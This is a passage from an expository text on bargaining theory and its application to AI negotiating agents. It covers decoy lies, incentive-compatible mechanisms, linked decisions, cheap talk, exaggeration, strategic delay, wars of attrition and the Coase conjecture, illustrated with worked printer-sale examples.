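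Now the village postman invents a letter for a house 2.5 kilometres along the middle road. His own trip still seems to take 20 kilometres, since he could go out that way, but the combined trip now seems to need a 5-kilometre detour. The apparent saving shrinks, and the chance that he must deliver everything drops from 75 to 70 per cent. He skips the imaginary stop whenever he goes, so he expects to walk 14 kilometres instead of 15. His colleague expects to walk 7.5 instead of 5. The lie therefore adds 1.5 kilometres of pointless walking to their expected total.

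According to Zlotkin and Rosenschein, profitable decoys are common in subadditive domains, where doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. The liar doesn't need to know all of the other agent's tasks. In the lying-postman paper, decoys never help the liar if the roads form no loops, but hiding a letter can help if a lottery may also decide who delivers which letters. These results apply to tasks that agents can hand to each other without conflict, not to issues such as a delivery date that one side wants early and the other wants late.

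### Agents that refuse every loss

Large contracts add a search problem, because the value of one term may depend on how the agents settle another. A hundred yes-or-no terms allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰ packages. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, mention an earlier design by Klein and colleagues in which a mediator program looks for good packages by simulated annealing, a search method that avoids getting stuck by accepting some changes for the worse, and fewer as it goes on. In 2003, Klein and colleagues published simulations of mediated contracts in which tactics that were better for each agent individually left both worse off.

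The delivery and payment example shows how this can happen. Suppose each term must go entirely to one side, and the mediator starts from the contract that gives each side 30 points, then proposes changing one term at a time. Giving delivery to the customer raises the customer's score to 100 and lowers the supplier's to zero. Changing the payment term instead does the reverse. If both agents reject any change that lowers their own score, they stay at a total of 60.

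If both agents accept losses of up to 30 points, the supplier first gives up delivery and the customer then gives up payment. Each then has 70 points, and they stop because any further change would lose one of them 70. If only the supplier's agent accepts losses, bargaining stops after the first change, leaving the customer with 100 and the supplier with nothing. Refusing losses is the better tactic whatever the other agent does, since it brings 100 instead of 70 if the other accepts them and 30 instead of zero if the other refuses. An agent can make the trade fail this way without saying anything false.

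Robu and Klein speed up the search by grouping terms that affect one another. If a hundred terms fall into five groups of 20, connected by only six terms, the number of packages to examine drops to about 335 million. But their method relies on the preferences the two sides report, so false reports would lead it to a contract that fits those reports very well instead of the principals' real preferences.

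### What it costs to make honesty pay

One could design the rules so that agents have no reason to misreport. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that this usually involves some loss when nobody can check the reports, even if the two sides agree on how much each should get overall.

In their illustration, two people divide food and sports equipment. One of them either badly wants both kinds of goods, especially the equipment, or wants both only mildly and prefers the food. The ideal rule gives this person nearly everything in the first case and very little in the second, so the person will always claim the first. To prevent that, the rule must give more than the ideal share to someone who reports mild interest and less than the ideal share to someone who reports strong interest.

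The least wasteful way to deter lying also distorts the mix of goods. When someone reports a strong desire for the equipment, giving them less food hurts a liar, who prefers food, more than it hurts someone who really wants the equipment. The honest person then receives a mix that both sides would like to change, but the rules must forbid this, because lying becomes attractive again if people expect to renegotiate. Pratt and Zeckhauser suspect that real bargains often end with such a poor mix, and mention professors who teach less than they would be willing to and earn less than they would like.

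### Linking many decisions

The surplus lost in getting two parties to report honestly can shrink if they have many things to decide. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) starts with two people who must choose between two options. Each has a strong or a weak preference for one of them. Asking how strongly they feel is useless, because both will say "strongly". The best they can do is vote and toss a coin if they disagree.

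With two such decisions, a rule can require each person to mark one as more important. If they disagree about a decision, the person who marked it wins, and a coin toss settles it if both or neither did. When the two disagree and one cares more, deciding by coin toss alone gives the wrong result half the time, while linking the decisions gives it a quarter of the time. Some errors remain because a person who feels equally strongly about both decisions has to mark one at random. In equilibrium, nobody misstates which option they prefer, so nobody feigns opposition either.

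The rule makes honesty the better choice for both agents when they negotiate delivery and payment. If the customer's agent marks delivery and the supplier's agent marks payment, each side scores 70. If the supplier's agent falsely marks delivery, both terms go to a coin toss and the supplier averages 50. If the customer's agent lies instead and marks payment, the supplier averages 50 when its own agent is honest and gets 30 when its agent also lies. Under the points program, the supplier could gain 8 by claiming to care about delivery almost as much as the customer did, but an agent that can only name its more important term cannot make that claim.

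Jackson and Sonnenschein extend the idea to sales. A good costs the seller either 0 or 8 and is worth either 2 or 10 to the buyer, with even odds. If the price is always halfway between the two reported figures, a seller with a cost of 0 expects to gain 3 by being honest and 4.5 by claiming a cost of 8. Honest trade would yield an average surplus of 3.5 per good. A rule that removes the incentive to lie has to block some of the small deals, and the best such rule yields an average of about 3.33.

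Suppose the two sides trade many such goods at once, and the seller must label exactly half of them as costing 0 and half as costing 8. The seller can then lie only by swapping labels, which would make it sell the costly goods too cheaply and fail to sell some of the cheap ones. In the revised paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) prove that the outcome approaches full efficiency in every equilibrium as the number of linked decisions grows. An agent that is as honest as its quota permits also secures close to its full expected gain, whatever the other agent does. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, correct a bound in the argument and confirm that the share of lies approaches zero. *A note on linked bargaining* presents a refined version for buyers and sellers that approaches efficiency exponentially fast.

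The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The decisions must be numerous, similar and independent of one another, and the total value to each side must be the sum of its values for the separate decisions. Each side must know its own values, and whoever sets the quotas must know how often each value occurs and be able to enforce the limit. The quota would force a seller whose goods all happen to cost 8 to label half of them as cheap, so the rules may have to let such a seller withdraw. These conditions roughly fit two companies that trade hundreds of unrelated parts, but not two agents settling one delivery date and one payment date.

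### Package offers when the total is known

Ordinary negotiators have nobody to set quotas for them. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) shows that they may not need quotas if they know the total surplus available, even if they don't know which issues it comes from.

In their example, Alice has four rugs that she might sell to Bob. Two are worth 0 to her and two are worth 8. Bob values two at 10 and two at 2. Both know that each of the four possible combinations of their values occurs once, but neither knows how the other values any particular rug. Bob values three of the rugs more than Alice does, so those three should be sold. Together they are worth 22 to Bob and 8 to Alice, so the surplus is 14.

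If Alice and Bob haggle over each rug separately, no equilibrium is efficient. Alice's two rugs cost her nothing, but Bob values one of them at only 2, so to sell both immediately she would have to ask no more than 2 for each. She prefers to ask more at first, sell the rug that Bob values at 10, and lower the price of the other later. The delay wastes part of the surplus.

Package offers remove the reason to misreport. Alice can say what each rug is worth to her, demand a total gain of 7, and let Bob choose the rugs. He picks the right three and pays 15, which covers the 8 they are worth to her and the 7 she demanded, and he gains 7 as well. If Alice wants a bigger share, she can demand it. Lying about a rug would only risk leading Bob to the wrong choice and shrinking the total gain they share. Jackson and colleagues prove that with such offers every equilibrium is efficient and immediate,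 and that the exact split depends on how patient each side is.

An offer that prices every combination of 20 rugs would need more than a million prices. An offer that states a value for each rug, plus one overall demand, needs only 21 numbers. The theorem covers both kinds of offer.

The result is more fragile when the total is only nearly known. Suppose Bob values a single rug at 10 and is almost certain that it is worth 8 to Alice, with a tiny chance that it is worth 0. In one equilibrium, Alice asks for 10, Bob refuses, and they trade at 9 a round later. If a round's delay reduces the value by a fifth, they lose that fifth needlessly. Alice asks for 10 at first because Bob would take any other price as proof that the rug is worth 0 to her. To rule out such beliefs, the proof assumes that each side occasionally makes a random move, so an unexpected offer might be a mistake.

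*Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) adds laboratory experiments to the theory. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler) also finds that people's success depends on whether they can bargain over bundles.

### Two assets and one owner or two

Quotas and known totals work best with many issues, because unusual values then tend to average out. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) ask what is possible with only two assets. Each of the two parties privately knows what it would gain from owning either asset alone or both. As in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, participation is voluntary and no outsider contributes money.

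The answer depends on who owns the assets at the start and whether the assets are complements (worth more together than the sum of their separate values) or substitutes (worth less).

| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Full efficiency impossible | Possible for some distributions of values |
| Substitutes | Possible for some distributions of values | Full efficiency impossible |

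Two complementary patents should always end up with the same company. If one company already owns both, it can only keep or sell the pair, so some worthwhile sales must fail, as in the printer problem. Suppose instead that each company owns one patent, worth at most 10 to its owner, and that the pair is worth 25 to one of them. That company can pay more than 10 for the other patent and still come out ahead. Full efficiency is possible when such cases are common enough.

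When two patents are substitutes, a company that already has one gains relatively little from the other, while the rival that owns the other may value it highly and must be paid enough to part with it. Figueroa and Skreta show that no bargaining procedure can then complete every worthwhile trade, whatever the distribution of values. If one company owns both patents, an efficient procedure may exist, because the company may want to get rid of one, for instance to avoid maintenance fees. That possibility depends on the cost of keeping an unwanted patent, so it disappears if the owner can discard one for free.

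## Theory of cheap talk: when unverifiable claims still inform

The offers in the sealed-bid game were binding, but most of what negotiating agents write to each other is not. An agent that says it can't go below 95 can accept 85 a minute later, and the other side can't check its true limit. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds no one and can't be verified. When both agents are known to exaggerate, the obvious response is for them to ignore each other's messages.

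### Why ignoring all talk is always an equilibrium

Suppose the buyer's agent bases its bid on its own principal's value and the known odds, and ignores the seller's messages. The seller's agent then gains nothing by choosing its words carefully, so it may as well send messages unrelated to its principal's cost. The buyer's agent is right to ignore such messages, so neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that this "babbling" equilibrium always exists, even where both sides would gain from an honest conversation.

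They also think it is absurd in such cases. In one of their examples, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and her employer must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer has no reason to doubt her. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability.

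Claims about reservation prices look like that second case. A seller would like the buyer to think its cost is higher than it is, whatever the true cost. Talk can still be informative if exaggerating might hurt the speaker, either by prompting a response the speaker doesn't want or by ending the negotiation.

### Coarse claims when interests partly agree

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who wants to mislead the listener, but only to a limited degree. They showed that in equilibrium the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

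Suppose a customer's agent tells a supplier how urgent an order is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the supplier then sets a priority on the same scale. The supplier wants the priority to match the urgency. The customer wants it 10 points higher, but no more, because goods that arrive too early need storage. For each side, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the priority set and the one it wants. Before the agent reports, the supplier thinks all levels of urgency are equally likely.

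Customers can't credibly report exact figures here. If the supplier believed them, a customer with an urgency of 25 would report 35. If the supplier subtracted 10 to correct for this, the customer would report 45, and subtracting more would only lead the customer to add more. Customers can still convey some information by choosing between two words. They say "routine" if their urgency is below 30 and "urgent" if it is above, and the supplier responds with the midpoint of the range indicated, 15 or 65.

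A customer with an urgency of 25 would like a priority of 35. Saying "routine" gets the customer 20 points less than that and saying "urgent" gets 30 points more, so the customer does better with the honest answer, "routine". At an urgency of 30, either word results in a priority 25 points from the customer's ideal, which is why the line between "routine" and "urgent" falls there. The supplier's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) drops from 29 points without talk to 18 with it.

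Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives the rule that in such examples each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the speaker's bias. A bias of 10 allows two ranges, and a bias of 5 allows three, divided at about 13 and 47. With a bias of 25 or more, only one range is possible, so talk conveys nothing. An agent that calls delivery "urgent" may therefore be more believable than one that rates its urgency at 83, because the first agent can exaggerate only by a large amount.

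### Saying "keen" before the bids

In a sale, the risk of losing the deal limits exaggeration. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) adds a conversation to the sealed-bid game. Each side says whether it is keen to trade before submitting an offer. Saying "keen" makes a deal more likely but gets the speaker a worse price, so only principals with a lot to gain say it.

The printer market can show how this works, using illustrative numbers that are not from Farrell and Gibbons. Values and costs are again equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 120. A buyer's agent says "keen" if its principal values the printer at 102 or more, and a seller's agent says "keen" if its principal's cost is 78 or less. Their messages determine which price both sides then expect.

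| Who says "keen" | Expected price | When the printer sells |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | Always |
| Only the buyer | 96 | If the seller's cost is 96 or less |
| Only the seller | 84 | If the buyer's value is 84 or more |
| Neither | None (the buyer bids 60 and the seller asks 120) | Never |

Once the messages are out, no agent can gain by offering a different price, so the only thing left to check is whether it would gain by sending the other message. A buyer that values the printer at 114 and says "keen" has a 30% chance of paying 90 and a 30% chance of paying 96, for an average gain of 12.6. If it said "not keen", it would pay only 84 but trade only with keen sellers, for an average gain of 9. A buyer that values the printer at 100 gains an average of 4.2 by saying "keen" and 4.8 by saying "not keen". The threshold is 102, where the buyer gains the same from either message. By symmetry,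 the seller's threshold is 78.

The messages are therefore informative even though nobody can check them. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found a similar trade-off among online sellers. Those who ask round prices get lower offers but make more sales.

With this conversation, the average surplus per meeting is 8.1. Without it, the average is 7.5 if everyone expects a price of 90, so talk recovers part of the loss. But the smooth bidding rules yield 8.44 without any talk, and honest agents would realise 10. No conversation can raise the equilibrium figure above 8.44, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit covers procedures that include messages. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* reports that people in laboratories exceed this limit when they can talk first.

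Talk also changes which deals fail. If the buyer's value is 104 and the seller's cost is 92, the deal fails under the smooth bidding rules because its surplus of 12 is below 15. With talk, the buyer says "keen" and the seller accepts 96. But in the original example, with a value of 100 and a cost of 80, neither agent is quite eager enough to say "keen", so the talks end at once and the agents lose a surplus of 20. The smooth rules would have produced a sale at 90.

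### When the seller posts the price

The effect of cheap talk depends on what happens after it. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, study a seller who, after the talk, posts a price that the buyer can only accept or refuse. They prove that for a single good, talk helps neither side, however many rounds it lasts. Any equilibrium with talk gives every type of buyer and seller the same expected gain as one in which the messages carry no information. Roughly, the buyer cares only about the price a message leads to, so every buyer who might purchase wants to send the message that leads to the lowest price.

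In their example, a buyer values the good at $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5, 30 and 65 per cent. The seller's cost is $40 with 40 per cent probability and zero otherwise. Without talk, the seller always charges $50. On average, the seller gains $11.90 and the buyer gains $2.50.

The buyer could propose a code in which "A" means its value is $100 or $10 and "B" means its value is $50. After "B", the seller would charge $50. After "A", a seller with a cost of $40 would charge $100, and a seller with no cost would charge $10. If the buyer keeps to the code, these prices are the seller's best responses and every worthwhile deal closes. The seller's average gain rises to $15.60 and the buyer's to $2.70.

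But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by saying "B", while saying "A" gives it a 60 per cent chance of buying at $10, for an average gain of $24. The seller foresees this and ignores the message, so both sides lose the improvement. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser note that the code would work if a third party enforced it, and might work if the two sides dealt with each other repeatedly. Enforcement would raise the total gain from $14.40 to $18.30 and leave no type of buyer or seller worse off than without talk. In this small example, both principals would want a rule against misreporting.

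Talk can help without enforcement when the private information covers several goods or several versions of one good. In another of their examples, a dealer has one car, which cost $30 and is either red or blue. Half the buyers are sticklers, who would pay $40 for a car in their preferred colour and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their preferred colour and $46 for the other. If the dealer reveals the colour and posts a price without hearing from the buyer, the best price is $46. The dealer then gains $8 on average and the buyer $0.50.

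If buyers name their preferred colour before they learn which car is for sale, the dealer charges $40 when it matches and $46 when it doesn't. The dealer's average gain rises to $9 and the buyer's to $2. If both colours are equally likely, an enthusiast gains $4 on average whether it names its true preference or the other colour, so it has no incentive to lie. The buyer has to name a colour first because a buyer who already knew the car was red would always claim to prefer red, and the dealer would ignore the claim.

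Informative talk doesn't always benefit both sides. In a third example, a seller of two goods asks the buyer which one they value more, then posts prices. The seller's average profit rises from $335 to $339, while the buyer's gain falls from $15 to $11. Refusing to answer doesn't protect the buyer, because the seller can treat silence as an answer.

### Exaggeration that informed listeners can undo

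In all these examples, words have whatever meaning the equilibrium gives them, so the examples don't explain why real claims are so often inflated. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) derive inflated claims by assuming that some listeners believe what they hear, or that lying itself makes the speaker worse off.

Suppose the customer who wants a priority 10 points above the true urgency faces a scale with no upper limit. The customer sends the same claim to many suppliers and cares about their average response. If half of them believe every claim, the customer exaggerates by 20 points, claiming 70 when the true urgency is 50. The credulous suppliers set a priority of 70, while the informed ones subtract 20 and set 50. The average is 60, which is what the customer wants, so it has no reason to claim more or less.

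In general, the exaggeration equals the bias divided by the share of credulous listeners, so claims are most inflated when few listeners believe them. If only one supplier in ten is credulous, the exaggeration grows to 100 points, because each credulous supplier must be misled further to move the average by 10. The informed suppliers still work out the exact truth, so only the credulous ones are misled.

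Bluffs cancel out most completely in this case, because a listener who knows the rate of exaggeration loses no information even though every claim is false. Some deals can still fail, as they did in the sealed-bid game.

A cost of lying has a similar effect when there is only one supplier and it is fully informed. The cost may be a penalty, the work of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. In Kartik's version, it grows with the square of the lie's size. Suppose the customer minds a 10-point lie as much as a 10-point error in the priority. Most customers then exaggerate by close to 10 points, and the supplier reads a claim of 60 as 50. These numerical claims convey far more than the words "routine" and "urgent" did when lying had no cost.

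Nobody is misled, but the customers still bear the cost of lying. If a customer with an urgency of 50 claimed 50 to avoid that cost, the supplier would read the claim as 40. If all customers were honest, the supplier would learn at least as much and the customers would avoid the cost, but no customer can bring this about alone.

### A ceiling on claims and an unknown rate

The supplier can't decode every claim if claims have a maximum. If the urgency scale stops at 100, customers near the top have little room to exaggerate. With the same bias and cost of lying, customers below about 86 still reveal their urgency, but everyone above that claims 100. The supplier can't tell them apart and gives them all a priority of about 93. Kartik shows that some customers bunch at the maximum however high the cost of lying is, as long as no claim costs the most urgent customer less than the truth. As the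 cost of lying becomes small, nearly everyone claims the maximum.

If terms are labelled "critical", "important" or "flexible", an agent can call every term critical, and the other side then learns nothing about which one to concede. Asking agents to divide 100 points between the terms prevents this, because points given to delivery can't also go to payment, but agents can still misstate their priorities.

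To discount a claim correctly, the buyer's agent must also know how much the seller exaggerates. Suppose the printer's seller claims a limit of 95, and the buyer's agent knows that some sellers add 15 to their true limit while others add 3, so the true limit is either 80 or 92. The buyer values the printer at 100, and its agent makes a final offer halfway between 100 and its estimate of the seller's limit.

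If the buyer discounts the seller's claim too much and assumes a limit of 80 when the truth is 92, it offers 90 and loses a sale that would have created a surplus of 8. If it discounts the claim too little, it offers 96 to a seller who would have taken 80. The printer still sells, but the buyer overpays, so the mistake changes only how the two sides split the surplus.

### What this suggests about AI agents

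None of these models describes AI agents, so applying them here is an inference. Two agents could probably discount each other's claims well if each exaggerated in a consistent way that the other knew. Thousands of negotiations by copies of the same agent might reveal such a pattern more clearly than a few meetings with a human negotiator would. A company could also run the other side's model itself, give it limits, and measure how far its claims exceed them.

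Knowing the model may not be enough, however, because the hidden system prompt also shapes the agent's behaviour. One principal may have asked for frankness and another for toughness. If their agents write similar messages, the other side has to discount both equally, so the frank agent's position looks weaker than it is. Its principal then has a reason to ask it to exaggerate more next time.

Widespread scepticism might not end the exaggeration either. Kartik and colleagues point out that exaggeration can persist even when the listener isn't credulous, as long as the speaker thinks it might be. If principals suspect that some agents take claims at face value, two sophisticated agents may keep sending each other inflated claims that neither believes.

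After a model update, a discount that used to work could be too large or too small. If the new version of a seller's agent adds 3 to its limit instead of 15, a buyer's agent that still subtracts 15 will offer 90, which a seller with a limit of 92 will refuse. An update that makes an agent more honest could therefore cause more failed deals until other agents adjust. If the update makes the agent exaggerate more, deals would still close in this example, but buyers would overpay. The seller's principal could announce that its agent has become more honest, but that announcement is also cheap talk unless the other side can test the new version.

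## Theory of delay: holding out, and what machine speed changes

A seller's agent loses nothing by claiming that it can't go below 95, so the buyer's agent has little reason to believe it. But if the seller's agent turns down 90 and then stays silent for several days, its principal loses something, because a later deal is worth less. Waiting can therefore convince the other side when a claim alone can't, but it uses up part of the surplus.

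In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides who know everything about each other take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks the surplus. They agree on the first offer. If the printer's surplus of 20 shrinks by a tenth each round, the seller opens at 90.53. The buyer accepts because this leaves it 9.47, the same as it would get by refusing and making its own best offer a round later. With shorter rounds, the price moves towards 90. Any long delay must therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as private information or stubbornness.

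### Why a costly wait is believable

Suppose everyone knows that the buyer values the printer at 100, but only the seller knows whether its cost is 80 or 88. If the buyer knew the cost, they would settle halfway between cost and value, at 90 or 94, so a seller whose cost is 80 would like the buyer to believe it is 88. Suppose also that a gain loses value at a rate of 10 per cent a day, so after *t* days it is worth e^(−0.1*t*) of its face value. The buyer pays 90 today, or 94 to a seller that stays silent for three and a half days, by which time a gain is worth about 70 per cent of its face value.

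A seller with a cost of 80 can gain 10 today or 14 later. It sells today because the later gain is worth only 9.9 now. A seller with a cost of 88 can gain 2 today or 6 later, and it waits because the later gain is worth 4.2 now. The buyer can tell them apart because the low-cost seller has more to lose from delay. But the wait destroys 3.5 of the 12 in surplus that the high-cost seller and the buyer could have shared. If that seller could prove its cost, it and the buyer would trade at 94 on the first day.

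Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, applies this reasoning to a sale in which the seller makes all the offers, the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, and the seller doesn't know the buyer's value. A high-cost seller begins with a price that no buyer would pay, to show that it loses little by waiting. In one example, the seller's cost lies between 0 and 1, the buyer's value lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and each round of delay removes a quarter of the deal's remaining value. Sellers with costs below 0.52 reveal their cost through their offer in the first round, those with costs from 0.52 to 0.67 in the second, and those with the highest costs in the fifth.

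Buyers can decode the inflated prices, as they could the sealed bids, but the delay still reduces the surplus. If the two sides' figures cover the same range, as in the printer market, at least 32 per cent of the possible surplus is lost, about twice the loss in the best sealed-bid equilibrium.

### When both agents wait for the other to speak

*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) models a negotiation in which either side can make the first offer and can wait as long as it likes before doing so. The paper opens with a 1969 newspaper report of an American and a North Korean general who sat across a table from each other for four and a half hours without speaking. Both sides in the model also begin in silence. The side that expects to gain more from a deal is less patient, so it makes the first offer.

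Cramton's formulas can be applied to the printer market, where values and costs lie anywhere between 60 and 120. Suppose again that delay shrinks the surplus at a rate of 10 per cent a day. If the buyer's value is 100 and the seller's cost is 80, both agents stay silent for almost 15 days. They then trade at 87.5 or 92.5, depending on who speaks first, but by then the surplus has shrunk from 20 to 4.6. Under the smooth sealed-bid rules, the same two agents would have traded at 90 immediately.

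If the cost is 90, the sealed bids produce no deal. Here, the buyer's agent makes an offer after almost 15 days, the seller's agent holds out for another four, and they settle at 95, the price honest agents would have agreed on at the start. By then the surplus has shrunk from 10 to 1.5.

Every worthwhile deal eventually closes in this model, but the average surplus per meeting is only 5.6, compared with 8.44 for the sealed bids and 10 for honest agents. The surplus is lower than with sealed bids because the agents cannot walk away for good after a failed first attempt. Cramton calculates that 43 per cent of principal types nevertheless do better with the longer talks. In the printer market, these are sellers with costs above about 94 and buyers with values below about 86, who rarely trade under sealed bids.

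This is one of a continuum of equilibria, and others waste less. In their survey *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) report that some equilibria with repeated offers come arbitrarily close to the sealed-bid figure of 8.44. The theory therefore shows that delay can reveal hidden limits, but not how much two particular agents would lose through delay.

### The war of attrition

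Agents can also hold out when there is nothing left to reveal. Suppose both know the printer sale has a surplus of 20, but each insists on more than half. They are in a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to concede, though waiting hurts both.

Suppose the seller's agent demands a share *a*₁ of the surplus and the buyer's agent demands a share *a*₂, with *a*₁ + *a*₂ greater than 1. Neither can concede at a predictable time. If the seller's agent were certain to concede on the third day, the buyer's agent would wait for that day, and the seller's agent would do better to concede at once. So each concedes at random, at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and conceding.

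If the buyer's agent concedes now, it gets 1 − *a*₁. Waiting for a short time d*t* costs it *r*(1 − *a*₁)d*t*, where *r* is the rate at which gains lose value. If the seller's agent concedes during that time, the buyer gets *a*₂ instead, which is *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1 more. With λ₁ as the rate at which the seller's agent concedes, the expected benefit of waiting is λ₁(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)d*t*. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

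λ₁ = *r*(1 − *a*₁)/(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1),

and the rate for the buyer's agent has *a*₂ in place of *a*₁ in the numerator.

If each demands 0.6 and *r* is 0.1 a day, each concedes at a rate of 0.2 a day. The combined rate is 0.4 a day, so the average standoff lasts 1/0.4 = 2.5 days. On average, 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 20 per cent of the surplus is lost to delay.

The general result holds because each agent is willing to concede at once. Its expected gain from the contest therefore equals what it would get by conceding immediately, which is 1 − *a*₂ for the seller and 1 − *a*₁ for the buyer, or 2 − *a*₁ − *a*₂ together. The lost share is the remaining *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1, the amount by which the two demands exceed the surplus, and it doesn't depend on the rate *r*.

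| Seller insists on | Buyer insists on | Share each demands | Average standoff at 10% a day | Surplus lost, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 89 | 55% | 1.1 days | 2 |
| 92 | 88 | 60% | 2.5 days | 4 |
| 95 | 85 | 75% | 10 days | 10 |
| 98 | 82 | 90% | 40 days | 16 |

The expected loss in money equals the gap between the two prices, regardless of how much waiting costs. If waiting cost 10 per cent an hour, the standoffs would last hours instead of days, but the losses would be the same. Making delay cheaper doesn't reduce the loss either, because the agents hold out for longer. At 10 per cent a year, the model predicts an average standoff of two and a half years between a seller at 92 and a buyer at 88. Nobody would argue over a printer for that long, so when delay costs little, something else, such as a deadline, must end the talks.

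The contest also has equilibria without delay. If both agents expect the buyer's agent to give in immediately, it does, and no surplus is lost.

### Agents that might really be immovable

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) removes this ambiguity by adding a small chance that a side is truly immovable. An immovable side always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. A flexible side can pretend to be immovable, and each day of refusal makes the pretense more convincing.

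Suppose each agent demands 60 per cent of the surplus and has a 1 per cent probability of being immovable. If waiting costs 10 per cent a day, an agent that has not conceded after ten days is immovable with a probability of 7 per cent. After 20 days, the probability is 55 per cent. After 23 days, it is 100 per cent for both agents, because any flexible agent would already have conceded. Two agents still negotiating then will never agree, but this happens in only one negotiation in 10,000. Delay causes almost all of the loss, which is slightly more than 20 per cent of the surplus.

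The outcome changes if one side has a stronger reputation for stubbornness. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the seller's agent is immovable and a 1 per cent chance that the buyer's is. The buyer's agent would need twice as long to become equally convincing, so it gives in immediately nine times in ten. A flexible seller then expects 11.6 of the 20, the buyer still expects 8, and the loss falls to about 2 per cent. A principal would therefore gain from an agent with a reputation for stubbornness, as long as the other side's agent doesn't have the same reputation.

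Asking for too much weakens an agent in this contest. Suppose the seller's agent insists on 95 and the buyer's agent on 90, and each again has a 1 per cent chance of being immovable. The buyer would gain only 5 by conceding, so it loses little by waiting. The seller would gain 10, so it loses twice as much by waiting. Now it is the seller's agent that gives in immediately nine times in ten.

Abreu and Gul prove that this pressure towards moderation can remove the loss entirely. If each side can imitate many kinds of immovable opponent, and real ones are extremely rare, agreement is almost immediate. Each side's share is then inversely proportional to its cost of waiting, so two equally patient principals would trade at 90. They note that in a related model by Compte and Jehiel, delay persists even when immovable opponents are this rare. The result also depends on the agents being free to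 choose a moderate demand, which an agent prompted to insist on 95 can't do.

### Faster messages

Using AI agents shortens the time between messages, but it doesn't change how quickly a principal loses value while there is no deal. A factory stalled by a missing part loses the same amount of money per hour whether the agents exchange messages every second or once a day.

In the war of attrition, only the second of these matters. Abreu and Gul prove that once both sides can make offers often enough, the order and exact timing of the offers no longer affect the outcome. These details were critical in the models of the 1980s, as Levin (2006) notes in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on Abreu and Gul's model. In Rubinstein's model, for example, relative speed affects the split even when both agents are very fast. If their principals are equally patient, and one agent takes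 a second to make a counter-offer while the other takes three, the faster one gets about three quarters of the surplus.

Faster offers can nearly eliminate the loss when only one side has private information and both know that a worthwhile deal exists. This is the Coase conjecture. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good loses its power over the price if it can change that price often.

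Suppose everyone knows that the seller's cost is 80, and the buyer values the printer at either 120 or 90, with even odds. If the seller could make only one offer, it would ask 120 and lose half the deals. But if it can make another offer after a refusal, it will be tempted to cut the price, and the buyer knows this. With one offer a day, and a tenth of the value lost each day, the formulas in Ausubel and colleagues give prices of 95.70, then 93, then 90. About 6 per cent of the surplus is lost. With one offer a minute, the opening price is less than 0.01 above 90, talks end within three offers, and almost no surplus is lost. A buyer that values the printer at 120 then passes for one that values it at 90, so its bluff changes only how the surplus is split.

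The price also falls quickly if the buyer's value can be anywhere from the seller's cost upwards. In an example with a cost of zero and an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the opening price is 4.2 per cent of the highest possible value with weekly offers and 1.63 per cent with daily ones. These results require buyers to judge each offer only by its price. If buyers also react to the seller's past behaviour, a seller may be able to start near the monopoly price and lower it very slowly, because buyers would take any faster cut as a sign that the price was about to collapse.

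When both sides have private limits, faster offers can make the outcome much worse. A low-cost seller that reveals its cost is in the position Coase described, and its price soon falls almost to that cost, so it would rather imitate a high-cost seller. To set themselves apart, high-cost sellers have to wait so long that imitating them is unprofitable, and they must wait longer when offers are faster. Ausubel and colleagues report that in the equilibria of this kind, including the one in Cramton's 1984 model, the chance of trade falls towards zero as the time between offers does.

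That doesn't happen in Cramton's 1992 model, because an agent that has made an offer can't revise it until the other side replies. With an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, cutting the minimum time between offers from a day to a minute changes the expected gains by less than 0.1 per cent. The rule is hard for people to follow, since both sides may want to resume talks early. It would be easier to build into a program, which could ignore messages for a set time.

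### What waiting costs an AI agent

An AI agent doesn't get tired or bored, so its cost of delay has to come from its principal's situation or the rules of the negotiation. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* gives two reasons to include such costs in models of automated bargaining: talks have to end within a reasonable time, and goods may lose value through decay or inflation. Each message also uses paid computing time.

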